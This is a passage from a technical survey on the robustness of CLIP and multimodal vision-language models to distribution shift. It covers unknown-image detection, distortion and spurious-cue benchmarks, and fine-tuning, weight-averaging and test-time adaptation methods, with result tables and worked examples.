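Most of these methods were developed on ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors with 17 different datasets as the known classes, and found that the ranking of the detectors changed repeatedly from dataset to dataset. On its weakest dataset, every detector accepted about 89% or more of the unknown images when set to accept 95% of the known ones (FPR95). In a smaller comparison, changing only the vision-language model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 cases.

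NegLabel's results varied especially widely. Compared with MCM, it lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs, and by 38.4 points on MNIST's handwritten digits. About 90% of the words it selected for the other datasets matched those it selected for ImageNet. Those words describe things found in ImageNet-style photographs, so they help little in deciding whether a picture shows a digit.

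The detectors also use different information. De la Jara and colleagues distinguish level (how similar the picture is to its best label) from sharpness (how far that label stands out from the rest). MCM uses only sharpness, so its score doesn't change if all similarities rise by 0.05. This works well on ImageNet, where a known object usually matches one of the 1,000 labels clearly better than the others. On a list of 200 bird species, a known bird resembles many labels, but it matches all of them better than a landscape does. MCM had an FPR95 of 23% there, while using the highest raw similarity gave 2%. On satellite images and line drawings, no label stands out for known images, and MCM performed close to chance.

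The result for birds agrees with a finding by Ming and colleagues. Softmax improved FPR95 by 26 points on ImageNet, but raw similarity did better on cat and dog breeds, with an FPR95 of 0.14% against 1.70% for softmax.

To avoid depending on one kind of information, De la Jara and colleagues combine level and sharpness with an existing detector's score. They convert each of the three values to a percentile among a sample of known images and keep the lowest. For example, if an image is at the 60th percentile on the original detector, the 40th on level and the 3rd on sharpness, its combined score is 3% and the system will probably reject it. The sample doesn't need category labels, but someone has to check that it contains only known classes. Averaged over the datasets, combining MCM with level and sharpness lowered its FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, which still leaves almost a third of the unknown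 images undetected.

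## Are multimodal language models more robust than CLIP?

Unlike CLIP, a multimodal language model contains a language model, which has learned from text what objects look like and where they usually occur. This knowledge might correct some of CLIP's errors, but only if the language model receives enough information from the image.

### From picture to answer

Most multimodal language models process pictures with an image encoder, often taken from a CLIP-type model. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and produces a vector for each. A small connecting network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the question and writes an answer. Developers train the combined system on pictures with questions and answers, a step called visual instruction tuning.

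Errors can carry over from the encoder to the language model. If the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for a jaguar and a leopard, the language model can't tell them apart. But the language model usually receives many patch vectors and can use the ones that matter for the question, whereas CLIP classifies a picture from a single vector. The language model may also have learned that jaguars have small spots inside their rosettes. Such knowledge causes errors when the model relies on what is usual instead of what the picture shows.

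### More than 60 models on the same questions

*VLM Robustness*, an unreviewed draft from 2025, compares more than 60 multimodal language models with more than 60 image encoders. The questions come from ImageNet and five shifted versions of it, and each offers the correct label and four wrong ones. In a first version of the test, the wrong labels were drawn at random from the other 999, and most models answered almost every question correctly. Random labels make the questions easy because they rarely include the ones a model is likely to confuse with the correct label. For a picture of a jaguar, "leopard" would be among the wrong labels only 0.4% of the time.

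The harder version uses wrong labels that are close in meaning to the correct one, according to ImageNet's category hierarchy. Using labels of visually similar categories instead gave much the same results. Picking from five options is far easier than picking from CLIP's usual 1,000, and guessing scores 20%, so the accuracies can't be compared with CLIP's ordinary ImageNet results. But the image encoders in this study were tested on the same short lists as the multimodal models.

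The draft plots each model's accuracy on the shifted questions against its accuracy on the ImageNet questions, and each kind of model falls along its own line. The line for multimodal language models is closer to the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal, so on average these models are more robust than image encoders with the same ImageNet accuracy.

The encoder still affects robustness most. Multimodal models with a SigLIP encoder are more robust than those with a CLIP encoder. Models with an encoder pretrained on web data are also more robust than models whose visual part is trained with the language model from the start.

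### What the language model adds

*VLM Robustness* reports that multimodal language models are more robust than CLIP-type models even when both use the same frozen encoder, so something other than the encoder contributes. Changing the prompts, image resolution or language model left the results on the same line, so these factors don't explain the advantage. Replacing the patch vectors with a single summary vector did not reduce robustness, so access to more detail doesn't seem to be the reason. 1,000 steps of instruction tuning were enough to reach the line, so the amount of tuning is unlikely to be the cause.

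The draft favors the explanation that questions teach a model which evidence to use. In the supporting experiment, a multimodal model was trained to produce one vector per input, with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. It fell on the line for multimodal models when trained on questions and answers, but on the line for CLIP-type models when trained on captions. However, training CLIP on instruction data brought no improvement, so questions alone are evidently not enough.

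A simplified mathematical model shows how the training task could change the line. It assumes a linear classifier with two categories. Let $\theta_{\text{tr}}$ be the direction in the vector space that separates the categories in the training data, and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\theta_{\text{shift}}$ the directions that separate them in the two test sets. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) \approx S\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}), \qquad S = \frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{shift}},\theta_{\text{tr}})\,r_{\text{shift}}}{\cos(\theta_{\text{ref}},\theta_{\text{tr}})\,r_{\text{ref}}}$$

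Here $r$ measures how clearly the categories differ in each test set, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which converts 50% accuracy to 0 and 84% to about 1. If $r$ is the same for both test sets and the cosines are 0.4 for the shifted set and 0.8 for the reference set, the slope $S$ is 0.5. A model with 84% accuracy on the reference set then scores 69% on the shifted one. If another training task raises the shifted set's cosine to 0.6, the shifted score rises to 77%.

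The derivation assumes without proof that questions turn the learned direction towards features that survive the shift, so the evidence for this explanation comes from the experiment.

### Distorted pictures

Multimodal models' advantage over CLIP on natural shifts need not extend to damaged images. On LAION-C, for example, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below a fine-tuned CLIP model on average. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 newer open models, from four families and with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 49 kinds of distortion. It applied 42 of these at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, in one form only, for a total of 133 settings. The main results cover nine of the models and exclude the two that reason at length before they answer.

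The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each family lost at the highest strength on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning.

| Distortion | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.5 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
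| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |

The largest single drop was 33.9 points, for the 8-billion-parameter Molmo2 under upsampling. Upsampling leaves resizing artefacts, and elastic distortion bends the picture locally. By contrast, strong JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate changes in colour and brightness better because these changes leave the layout within each patch intact. They did not test this explanation.

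How bad a picture looks to people poorly predicts how much accuracy a model loses. The mildest glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, more than most other distortions did at full strength. Stronger glass blur lowered it less, so the three settings may not form a proper scale for this distortion. Turning pictures upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, and mirroring them lowered it by 6.9. Some of that loss may not reflect a weakness in the models, because mirroring can change the correct answer to a question about left and right.

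The models also answer many questions without seeing anything. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench with the pictures and 42.0% without them. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each loss by what the picture contributes:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{distorted}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{no image}}}$$

Strong upsampling lowered this model's score by 30.2 points, or 63% of the 48.2 points it had gained from the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of specialist knowledge, the same distortion lowered the score by only 8.9 points, but that was 78% of the 11.4 points gained from the pictures.

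### Spurious correlations in everyday questions

CounterAnimal tests one kind of misleading cue, an animal's background. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects a wider range from general questions about pictures. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because a person is holding an umbrella, even though the picture shows sunshine.

They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected the errors that a misleading cue could explain. For each of these, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept a question only if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models. This left 124 spurious correlations, each with one original picture and ten generated ones that contain the cue.

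The table shows some of the 15 models they tested. Random guessing would score 40.7%, because many questions have only two or three options.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
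| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |

Every model scored below chance on the original pictures, but these questions were chosen because GPT-4o had got them wrong. That guarantees a low score for GPT-4o and disadvantages models that make similar mistakes. The generated pictures give a fairer estimate, although the 30-point rule also selected for difficult cues there. The best score on them was still only about 11 points above chance, so general training on images and text has not removed this weakness.

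Fine-tuning on the generated pictures helped with correlations absent from the fine-tuning data. Llama's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. Adding ordinary questions to the training data made both changes smaller, and Llama scored 71.2% on the original pictures and 64.7% on ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn to ignore a dominant cue and pay more attention to the whole scene. But the obvious answer is usually wrong in these training pictures, so a model could also improve just by learning to avoid it. That model would then do worse on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right.

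### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons step by step could notice that an umbrella doesn't prove rain. When Yang and colleagues asked models to reason this way, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 25.0%, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B did not improve and Llama got slightly worse. A prompt that warned of misleading features and asked the model to list them first worked better, raising the three models' accuracy to between 41.9% and 51.6%. This suggests that models benefit more from being told what to watch for than from reasoning at greater length.

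Reasoning can't restore information that the encoder has lost. Saxena and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro. On undistorted pictures, the version that reasons at length scored 50.0% and the ordinary version scored 35.2%. Under strong upsampling, they scored 26.9% and 26.3%, so the reasoning version lost almost all of its advantage.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, studied clear pictures with irrelevant additions. They took questions from two mathematics tests and one general test, and used an image-editing model to add something true but irrelevant to each picture, such as extra text or an object, without changing the correct answer. People checked every edit and kept 506.

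The five models listed below Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the table are versions of it with extra training in reasoning. The last column is the share of original accuracy that each model keeps.

| Model | Original pictures | With distractor | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 92.1% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 90.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 88.1% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 85.6% |
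| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 85.2% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary | 84.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 85.0% | 81.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 95.6% |

When distractors were added, all six reasoning models kept a smaller share of their accuracy than their base models did, and only MMR1 was still more accurate than its base model. When the same 506 pictures had blur, noise and similar damage instead, the reasoning models did about as well as their base models, so their extra sensitivity is specific to distracting content.

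GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53.4% of its wrong written answers but only 9.1% of its correct ones. Sun and colleagues infer that models go wrong by treating the distractor as evidence and carrying it through to the conclusion. But models can mention the distractor and still answer correctly, as the ordinary Qwen3-VL did in 35% of its correct answers.

GPT-5, released in 2025, is the newest closed model tested in the studies discussed here. Newer models may handle distractors and distortions better or worse.

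### Choosing a model by the cues it relies on

Models fail on different cues, so the most accurate one on a general test may be a poor choice for a particular use. Mohammad and Younis (*Shift-Reliance Alignment*, 2026) tried to predict which open model would be best for questions such as "is there a fork?". Their method doesn't require the models' answers on pictures from the intended use.

They measure a model's reliance on a cue by editing 100 labelled pictures. To test reliance on the scene, they erase the object, leave its usual companions in place and ask whether the object is there. As a control, they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. Reliance $R_j$ is the error rate on the misleading question minus the error rate on the control. The predicted error is then

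$$\hat{E} = E_0 + \sum_j R_j d_j$$

where $E_0$ is the error on ordinary questions and $d_j$ the share of questions in the new setting on which cue $j$ misleads. As an invented example with one cue, suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 40 points, and model B has 10% and 10 points. If the cue misleads on a tenth of the questions, A is better, with 9% against 11%. If it misleads on half, B is better, with 15% against 25%.

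A model's reliance on text, measured by pasting words onto pictures, predicted well whether real handwritten stickers naming another object would mislead it. The rank correlation was 0.76 across 30 models and 0.93 across the nine that Mohammad and Younis had not used to design the method. Reliance on text and reliance on the scene were not clearly related, so no single number describes how robust these models are to misleading cues. The type of scene cue also matters. Swapping backgrounds barely changed the accuracy of ten multimodal models on Waterbirds, where CLIP is sensitive to the background.

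A model's confidence does not reliably indicate when it is wrong. When overlaid text said that a visible object was absent, the models it misled still had an average confidence of 86%, compared with 94% on clean pictures. Methods that choose a model by confidence were more than 40 points behind the best one.

Mohammad and Younis fixed their predictions in advance for new pictures on which most questions were misleading. On two photo collections, OpenImages and Objects365, the model they chose had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model with the lowest ordinary error. On a third, COCO, their method brought no clear gain because nearly all the models answered the misleading questions correctly. The method also did not find the best model for the sticker photographs, where ordinary error on the original pictures poorly predicted error on the new ones.

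The reliance method still needs people to label between 650 and 1,200 pictures to calibrate the detector that estimates how often the scene is misleading. Testing every model directly on 400 labelled questions from the new setting gave almost the same error on OpenImages and Objects365 and a lower error on COCO. The reliance method is therefore most useful when one calibration set can be reused for many different tests.

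## Can CLIP be adapted to a new domain without losing robustness?

If no existing model is accurate enough for a task, a developer can fine-tune one on labelled images from that task. Fine-tuning CLIP usually raises its accuracy on images like the labelled ones, but can lower it on images that look different.

### What training on ImageNet costs

The linear classifier that OpenAI fitted to ImageNet's labels on top of CLIP did not raise average accuracy under shift. Radford and colleagues report that accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equate with roughly three years of progress on the benchmark. Of the seven shifted test sets, only ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet, showed a clear gain. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

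The loss in effective robustness is larger than these figures suggest, because a model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet is predicted to be more accurate under shift than one with 76%. The new classifier barely exceeded its prediction. Using fewer labels preserved more of the advantage, but with 16 labelled photographs per category, the classifier was less robust than zero-shot CLIP while only matching its accuracy on ImageNet.

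The image encoder stayed fixed in these experiments, and training it too reduces robustness more. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that full fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 on five shifted test sets from 58.4% to 52.8%. For the smaller ViT-B/32, it fell from 48.7% to 44.2%.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

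*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traces the loss of robustness to training the encoder and the final layer together. The final layer has one row of weights per category and often starts with random values. While the final layer learns, the encoder also changes, mainly in the vectors it produces for images like those in the training data. The final layer ends up fitted to these changed vectors. The vectors for other images change less, so the final layer fits them poorly.

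A small model with invented numbers shows the effect. Two weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$, stand in for the encoder, and a single weight $v$ is the final layer:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

The correct answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained model already has $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so it only needs to learn $v = 2$. The one training example is (1, 0), and the shifted test example is (0, 1). The correct answer is 2 for both.

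| What the developer trains | $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Everything, starting from $v = 0$ | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Final layer first, then everything | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Because $x_2$ is zero in the training example, training never changes $b_2$. Training both layers at once increases $v$ and $b_1$ until their product is 2. The model then gets the training example right, but $v$ is too small for inputs along $x_2$. If we train the final layer first, no error remains to change the encoder.

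Real pretrained features are imperfect, so the encoder still changes in the second stage, though much less. In one test on animal photographs, Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the image vectors. They moved an average of 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Training the final layer first reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. As predicted, the vectors moved more for images like the training data, but the difference was much smaller than in the simplified model.

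Across ten shifted test sets, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, training only the final layer 66.2%, and training the final layer before full fine-tuning 68.9%. Most of these experiments used other pretrained models. The next table shows the four that used CLIP ViT-B/16 and trained on ImageNet. The zero-shot row comes from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*.

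| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.7% | 71.5% | 52.4% | 40.5% | 27.8% |
| Final layer only | 79.7% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 46.4% | 45.7% |
| Final layer first | 81.7% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 48.4% | 49.1% |

Training the final layer first avoids most of the loss in robustness without lowering ImageNet accuracy. But it clearly beats zero-shot CLIP only on ImageNetV2, and on ImageNet-R it remains 4.7 points behind.

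Stopping full fine-tuning early does not make it as robust as training only the final layer. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using the shifted test images, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training the final layer alone. This advantage depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animal photographs, while training the final layer alone scored 66%.

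### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune CLIP in the ordinary way and then average each weight with its original value:

$$w = (1-a)\,w_{\text{zero-shot}} + a\,w_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards, $a = 0.5$ sets it to 0.4. The result is a single model of the original size, so running it takes no extra compute. The table gives the results for OpenAI's largest CLIP model.

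| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% |
| Average, $a = 0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% |

The averaged model beats both of the models it combines on every test set. It gains an average of 3.5 points over zero-shot CLIP on the shifted sets, but about half of that comes from ImageNetV2, and the average gain on the other four is 2.1 points. Its accuracy drops 9.9 points from ImageNet to the shifted sets, compared with 3.2 for zero-shot CLIP, because it gains more on ImageNet than on the shifted sets.

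The fully fine-tuned model here started with a final layer built from CLIP's text vectors instead of random weights. It still lost 4.8 points under shift, so starting this way doesn't fully preserve robustness.

Averaging CLIP's weights with the fine-tuned model's works because fine-tuning began from CLIP's own weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from random starting weights normally gives a model no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues do not fully explain why accuracy stays high along the line. The method is easier to understand when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, because averaging the weights then averages the two models' scores. Zero-shot CLIP tends to be more confident on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet photographs. If CLIP scores "lemon" 4 points above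 "orange" on a sketch and the fine-tuned model scores "orange" 1 point above "lemon", the average puts "lemon" ahead by 1.5 points.

The method also helped when zero-shot CLIP was weak. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places, but averaging still raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 3.5 points on the satellite images and 6.2 points on the wildlife photographs.

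### New domains and new categories together

An ordinary fine-tuned classifier can name only the categories in its training data. In *CLIPood*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023) aim to handle new domains without giving up CLIP's ability to accept new labels. They leave the text encoder unchanged and train the image encoder to match pictures with the text vectors of their labels.

Their loss takes into account that some wrong labels are further from the truth than others. Let $s_c$ be the similarity between the picture and label $c$, $y$ the correct label, and $t_{yc}$ the similarity between the text vectors of labels $y$ and $c$:

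$$L = -\log\frac{\exp(s_y/\tau)}{\sum_{c}\exp\big((s_c+\lambda(1-t_{yc}))/\tau\big)}$$

The added term raises each wrong label's score in the loss by an amount that grows with its distance from the correct label. Shu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3 and $\tau$ to 0.01. Suppose a picture of a dog has similarities of 0.27 to "dog", 0.24 to "cat" and 0.18 to "car", and the text similarity to "dog" is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.7 for "car". The term adds 0.03 to the score for "cat" and 0.09 to the score for "car", so all three labels score 0.27. The probability of "dog" in the loss falls from 95% to 33%, so training continues to lower the picture's similarity to "cat", and lowers its similarity to "car" further still. This preserves the relations between categories that CLIP learned from text.

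Shu and colleagues also average the weights of all the intermediate models in a training run, giving the most weight to those near the start and end. A model 1% of the way through counts about five times as much as one at the halfway point. On DomainNet this gave 63.5%, compared with 62.7% for the simpler averaging by Wortsman and colleagues.

"CLIPood: Generalizing CLIP to Out-of-Distributions" tested domain shift by training on all but one domain of a dataset and testing on the remaining one. Average accuracy over five datasets was 70.2% for zero-shot CLIP, 76.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 78.6% for CLIPood. Fine-tuning didn't reduce accuracy here, probably in part because the training images came from several domains. But much of the gain came from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs on which zero-shot CLIP reached only 33.4%. Without that dataset, the average gain over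 zero-shot CLIP was 1.2 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 for CLIPood.

Training CLIP with CLIPood on half the categories in each of 11 datasets raised accuracy on those categories from 69.3% to 83.9%. Accuracy on the other half, which were new to the fine-tuned model, barely changed, from 74.2% to 74.5%. CoOp, an earlier method that learns only the prompt, lowered accuracy on the new categories to 63.2%.

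The combined test uses an unseen domain and puts both trained and new categories on the label list. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 70.6% on DomainNet's paintings, and from 67.3% to 69.6% on clip art from OfficeHome, a set of household and office objects. The trained categories gained most. On OfficeHome's product pictures, for example, their accuracy rose from 89.5% to 93.1%, while accuracy on the new ones rose only from 88.1% to 88.3%. Because the new categories are on the list, the test doesn't measure whether the model can reject an object that has no matching label.

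### Learning the prompt instead of the encoder

Prompt learning leaves both encoders unchanged. CoOp replaces words such as "a photo of a" with vectors trained to raise the correct label's score. *CoDoL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the name of the domain, such as "cartoon", and another set of learned vectors for it. A small network adjusts these domain vectors for each picture.

Users don't need to know which domain a new picture belongs to. The method computes label probabilities with the prompt for each of the $K$ training domains and averages them:

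$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j(y\mid x)$$

If three domain prompts give "dog" probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%, the result is 60%.

The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains with a ViT-B/16 encoder. DigitDG combines four collections of digits. StyLIP is the strongest earlier prompt method in the comparison.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | DigitDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
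| Zero-shot CLIP | 95.8% | 80.6% | 78.6% | 65.8% |
| CoOp | 97.0% | 83.0% | 81.1% | 76.4% |
| StyLIP | 98.1% | 86.9% | 84.6% | 81.4% |
| CoDoL | 98.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |

CoDoL's lead over StyLIP is at most 1.6 points, so earlier methods had already achieved most of its gain over zero-shot CLIP. The gain is largest on digits, which are rare in CLIP's training data. Training on the other three collections raised accuracy on MNIST from 84.8% to 97.0%. CoDoL's average accuracy was lower when Zhang and colleagues trained it on only one domain, at 97.1% on PACS and 82.7% on VLCS.

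CLIP had probably seen many cartoons and sketches before this further training, so the tests of CoDoL and CLIPood can't show how well a model performs on a style it has never seen.

### Adapting to unlabelled images during use

None of these methods uses images from the new domain. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, distinguish this setting from test-time adaptation, in which the model adjusts itself to unlabelled images as they arrive. A common objective is to minimise entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels:

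$$H(p) = -\sum_{k}p_k\ln p_k$$

With two labels, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, and 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.06. Adaptation repeats four steps:

1. The model computes label probabilities for a small batch of new images.
2. The method averages the entropy of these predictions.
3. It changes a small set of weights slightly in the direction that lowers this average.
4. The model classifies with the new weights and moves on to the next batch.

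The changed weights affect every image. If most of the confident predictions are correct, making them more confident may also correct the model's response to a disturbance the images share, such as fog, and so improve its predictions on images it is less certain about.

But entropy contains no information about which label is correct. With two labels, let $z$ be the score of the first minus the score of the second, and $p$ the probability of the first. Then

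$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

The derivative is negative when the first label leads and positive when the second one does, so lowering the entropy always widens the lead. If the model gives a cat a 60% probability of being a dog, the update makes "dog" more likely. When many images in a batch have the same error, the shared weights move further towards it, so more images in the next batch get the wrong label, which strengthens the error again. In the worst case, the model gives every image the same label. Some methods add a diversity term that rewards an even spread of labels over the batch, but it can't identify which answers are wrong.

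*CLIPTTA* (2025) adapts CLIP at test time using a contrastive loss, the same kind used to train CLIP. On ImageNet and four shifted versions of it, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 63.4%, with gains of 1.9 to 6.2 points on individual datasets. Average accuracy on 11 specialised datasets was 69.8%. On EuroSAT's satellite images, CLIPTTA scored 22.3 points higher than CLIPArTT, another test-time method, so the choice of method can greatly affect results.

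### When the images or the prompts change

A deployed system may also receive label texts that differ from those its developers tested. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift*, tested damaged images, altered prompts and both together. Their system computes separate label scores in an image branch and a text branch and combines them:

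$$h = g\,h_{\text{image}} + (1-g)\,h_{\text{text}}$$

Entropy minimisation can move the weight $g$ towards the wrong branch. In an invented example with two labels, the image branch scores the correct label 2 points higher than the wrong one, but an altered prompt makes the text branch score the wrong label 4 points higher.

| Weight on the image branch | Leading label | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
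| 0 | wrong, by 4 | 98% |
| 0.5 | wrong, by 1 | 73% |
| 0.67 | tie | 50% |
| 1 | correct, by 2 | 88% |

If the weight on the image branch starts at 0.5, reducing it lowers the entropy fastest, but this makes the system more confident in its wrong answer. To reach the correct answer, the system would first have to pass through a tie between the two answers, where entropy is highest.

Chen and colleagues propose MG-MTTA, which keeps a running average of each branch's recent confident predictions. The method penalises giving more weight to the branch whose confidence pattern has drifted further from its average, and the penalty is stronger when the branches disagree. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet categories with CLIP ViT-B/16. The image results use the highest strength of damage in ImageNet-C, and the prompt results average four levels of alteration that keep the category the same. BATCLIP,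 an earlier method, adapts the image and text vectors themselves.

| Method | Damaged images | Altered prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 25.5% | 58.0% | 21.7% |
| Entropy only | 26.4% | 55.4% | 21.7% |
| Entropy and diversity | 26.3% | 55.4% | 21.8% |
| BATCLIP | 30.7% | 60.6% | 29.3% |
| MG-MTTA | 26.3% | 66.5% | 26.3% |

When the prompts changed, entropy minimisation lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and the diversity term didn't help. MG-MTTA raised accuracy by 8.5 points, to about what this encoder reaches with ordinary prompts. A user who controls the label texts could get much the same result by leaving them unchanged. When the images were damaged too, BATCLIP did better, but it still misclassified more than 70% of them.

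In a separate test with altered prompts, Chen and colleagues counted wrong predictions whose confidence scores rose after adaptation. The rate was 46.5% with entropy minimisation and 28.2% with MG-MTTA, while the total error rates were 56.0% and 34.5%. They argue that higher accuracy does not fully explain this reduction. But if both rates are shares of all predictions, confidence rose for 83% of the errors under entropy minimisation and 82% under MG-MTTA, which suggests that MG-MTTA had fewer confident errors mainly because it made fewer errors overall.

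### How much human labels have to add

Unlabelled images from the new domain can improve CLIP's accuracy there as much as many labelled images from the old domain. CLIPood used 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per category, or 16,000 in total, and raised average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet by 3.2 points. CLIPTTA used no labels and gained about 4.3 points on the same kinds of test, starting from almost the same zero-shot accuracy.

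For these shifts, a method that needs people to label new images should therefore gain clearly more than four points to justify the labelling. It should also be compared with weight averaging if labelled data from another domain are available, and with label-free corrections such as RoboShot if the problem is a known misleading cue. On tasks that zero-shot CLIP does badly, such as TerraIncognita, the gain to beat is larger, because using only labelled images from other locations raised accuracy by 27 points.

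Without labels from the new domain, though, a developer can't tell which method or setting works there. Wortsman and colleagues found that two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracies under shift that differed by up to 8 points. Test-time adaptation has the same problem, since confidence can rise while accuracy falls. If an object isn't on the label list, entropy minimisation only makes the model more confident in a wrong label, whereas a person could point out that the correct one is missing.

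## Can a few hundred chosen human labels restore reliability?

A recognition system in use soon collects many unlabelled images from its new setting, and labelling them all by hand would usually cost too much. In selective labelling, people label only the images expected to help most. Researchers have tested this on collections that mix domain shift with unknown categories, but their main experiments used small conventional classifiers, not CLIP.

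### What a deployed system collects

Wild data are the unlabelled images that a system collects in use. Bai and colleagues, whose example of a self-driving car introduced domain shift and semantic shift earlier, describe wild data as a mixture of three kinds of image:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{familiar}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{shifted}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of domain-shifted images and $\pi_s$ is the share of unknown-class images. If $\pi_c$ is 0.5 and $\pi_s$ is 0.1, then of 1,000 pictures from the car's camera, about 400 show vehicles in sunshine, 500 show vehicles in snow, and 100 show deer or other things outside the label list. The developer doesn't know these proportions or which kind each picture is.

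The system should label the snowy vehicles correctly and reject the deer. To test both, researchers keep the labels for half of the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 tiny images in ten categories. The other half goes into the wild data without labels. They add CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise as the domain-shifted data, and images from another collection, such as house numbers or textures, as the unknown data. The classifier is a Wide ResNet, a small conventional network.

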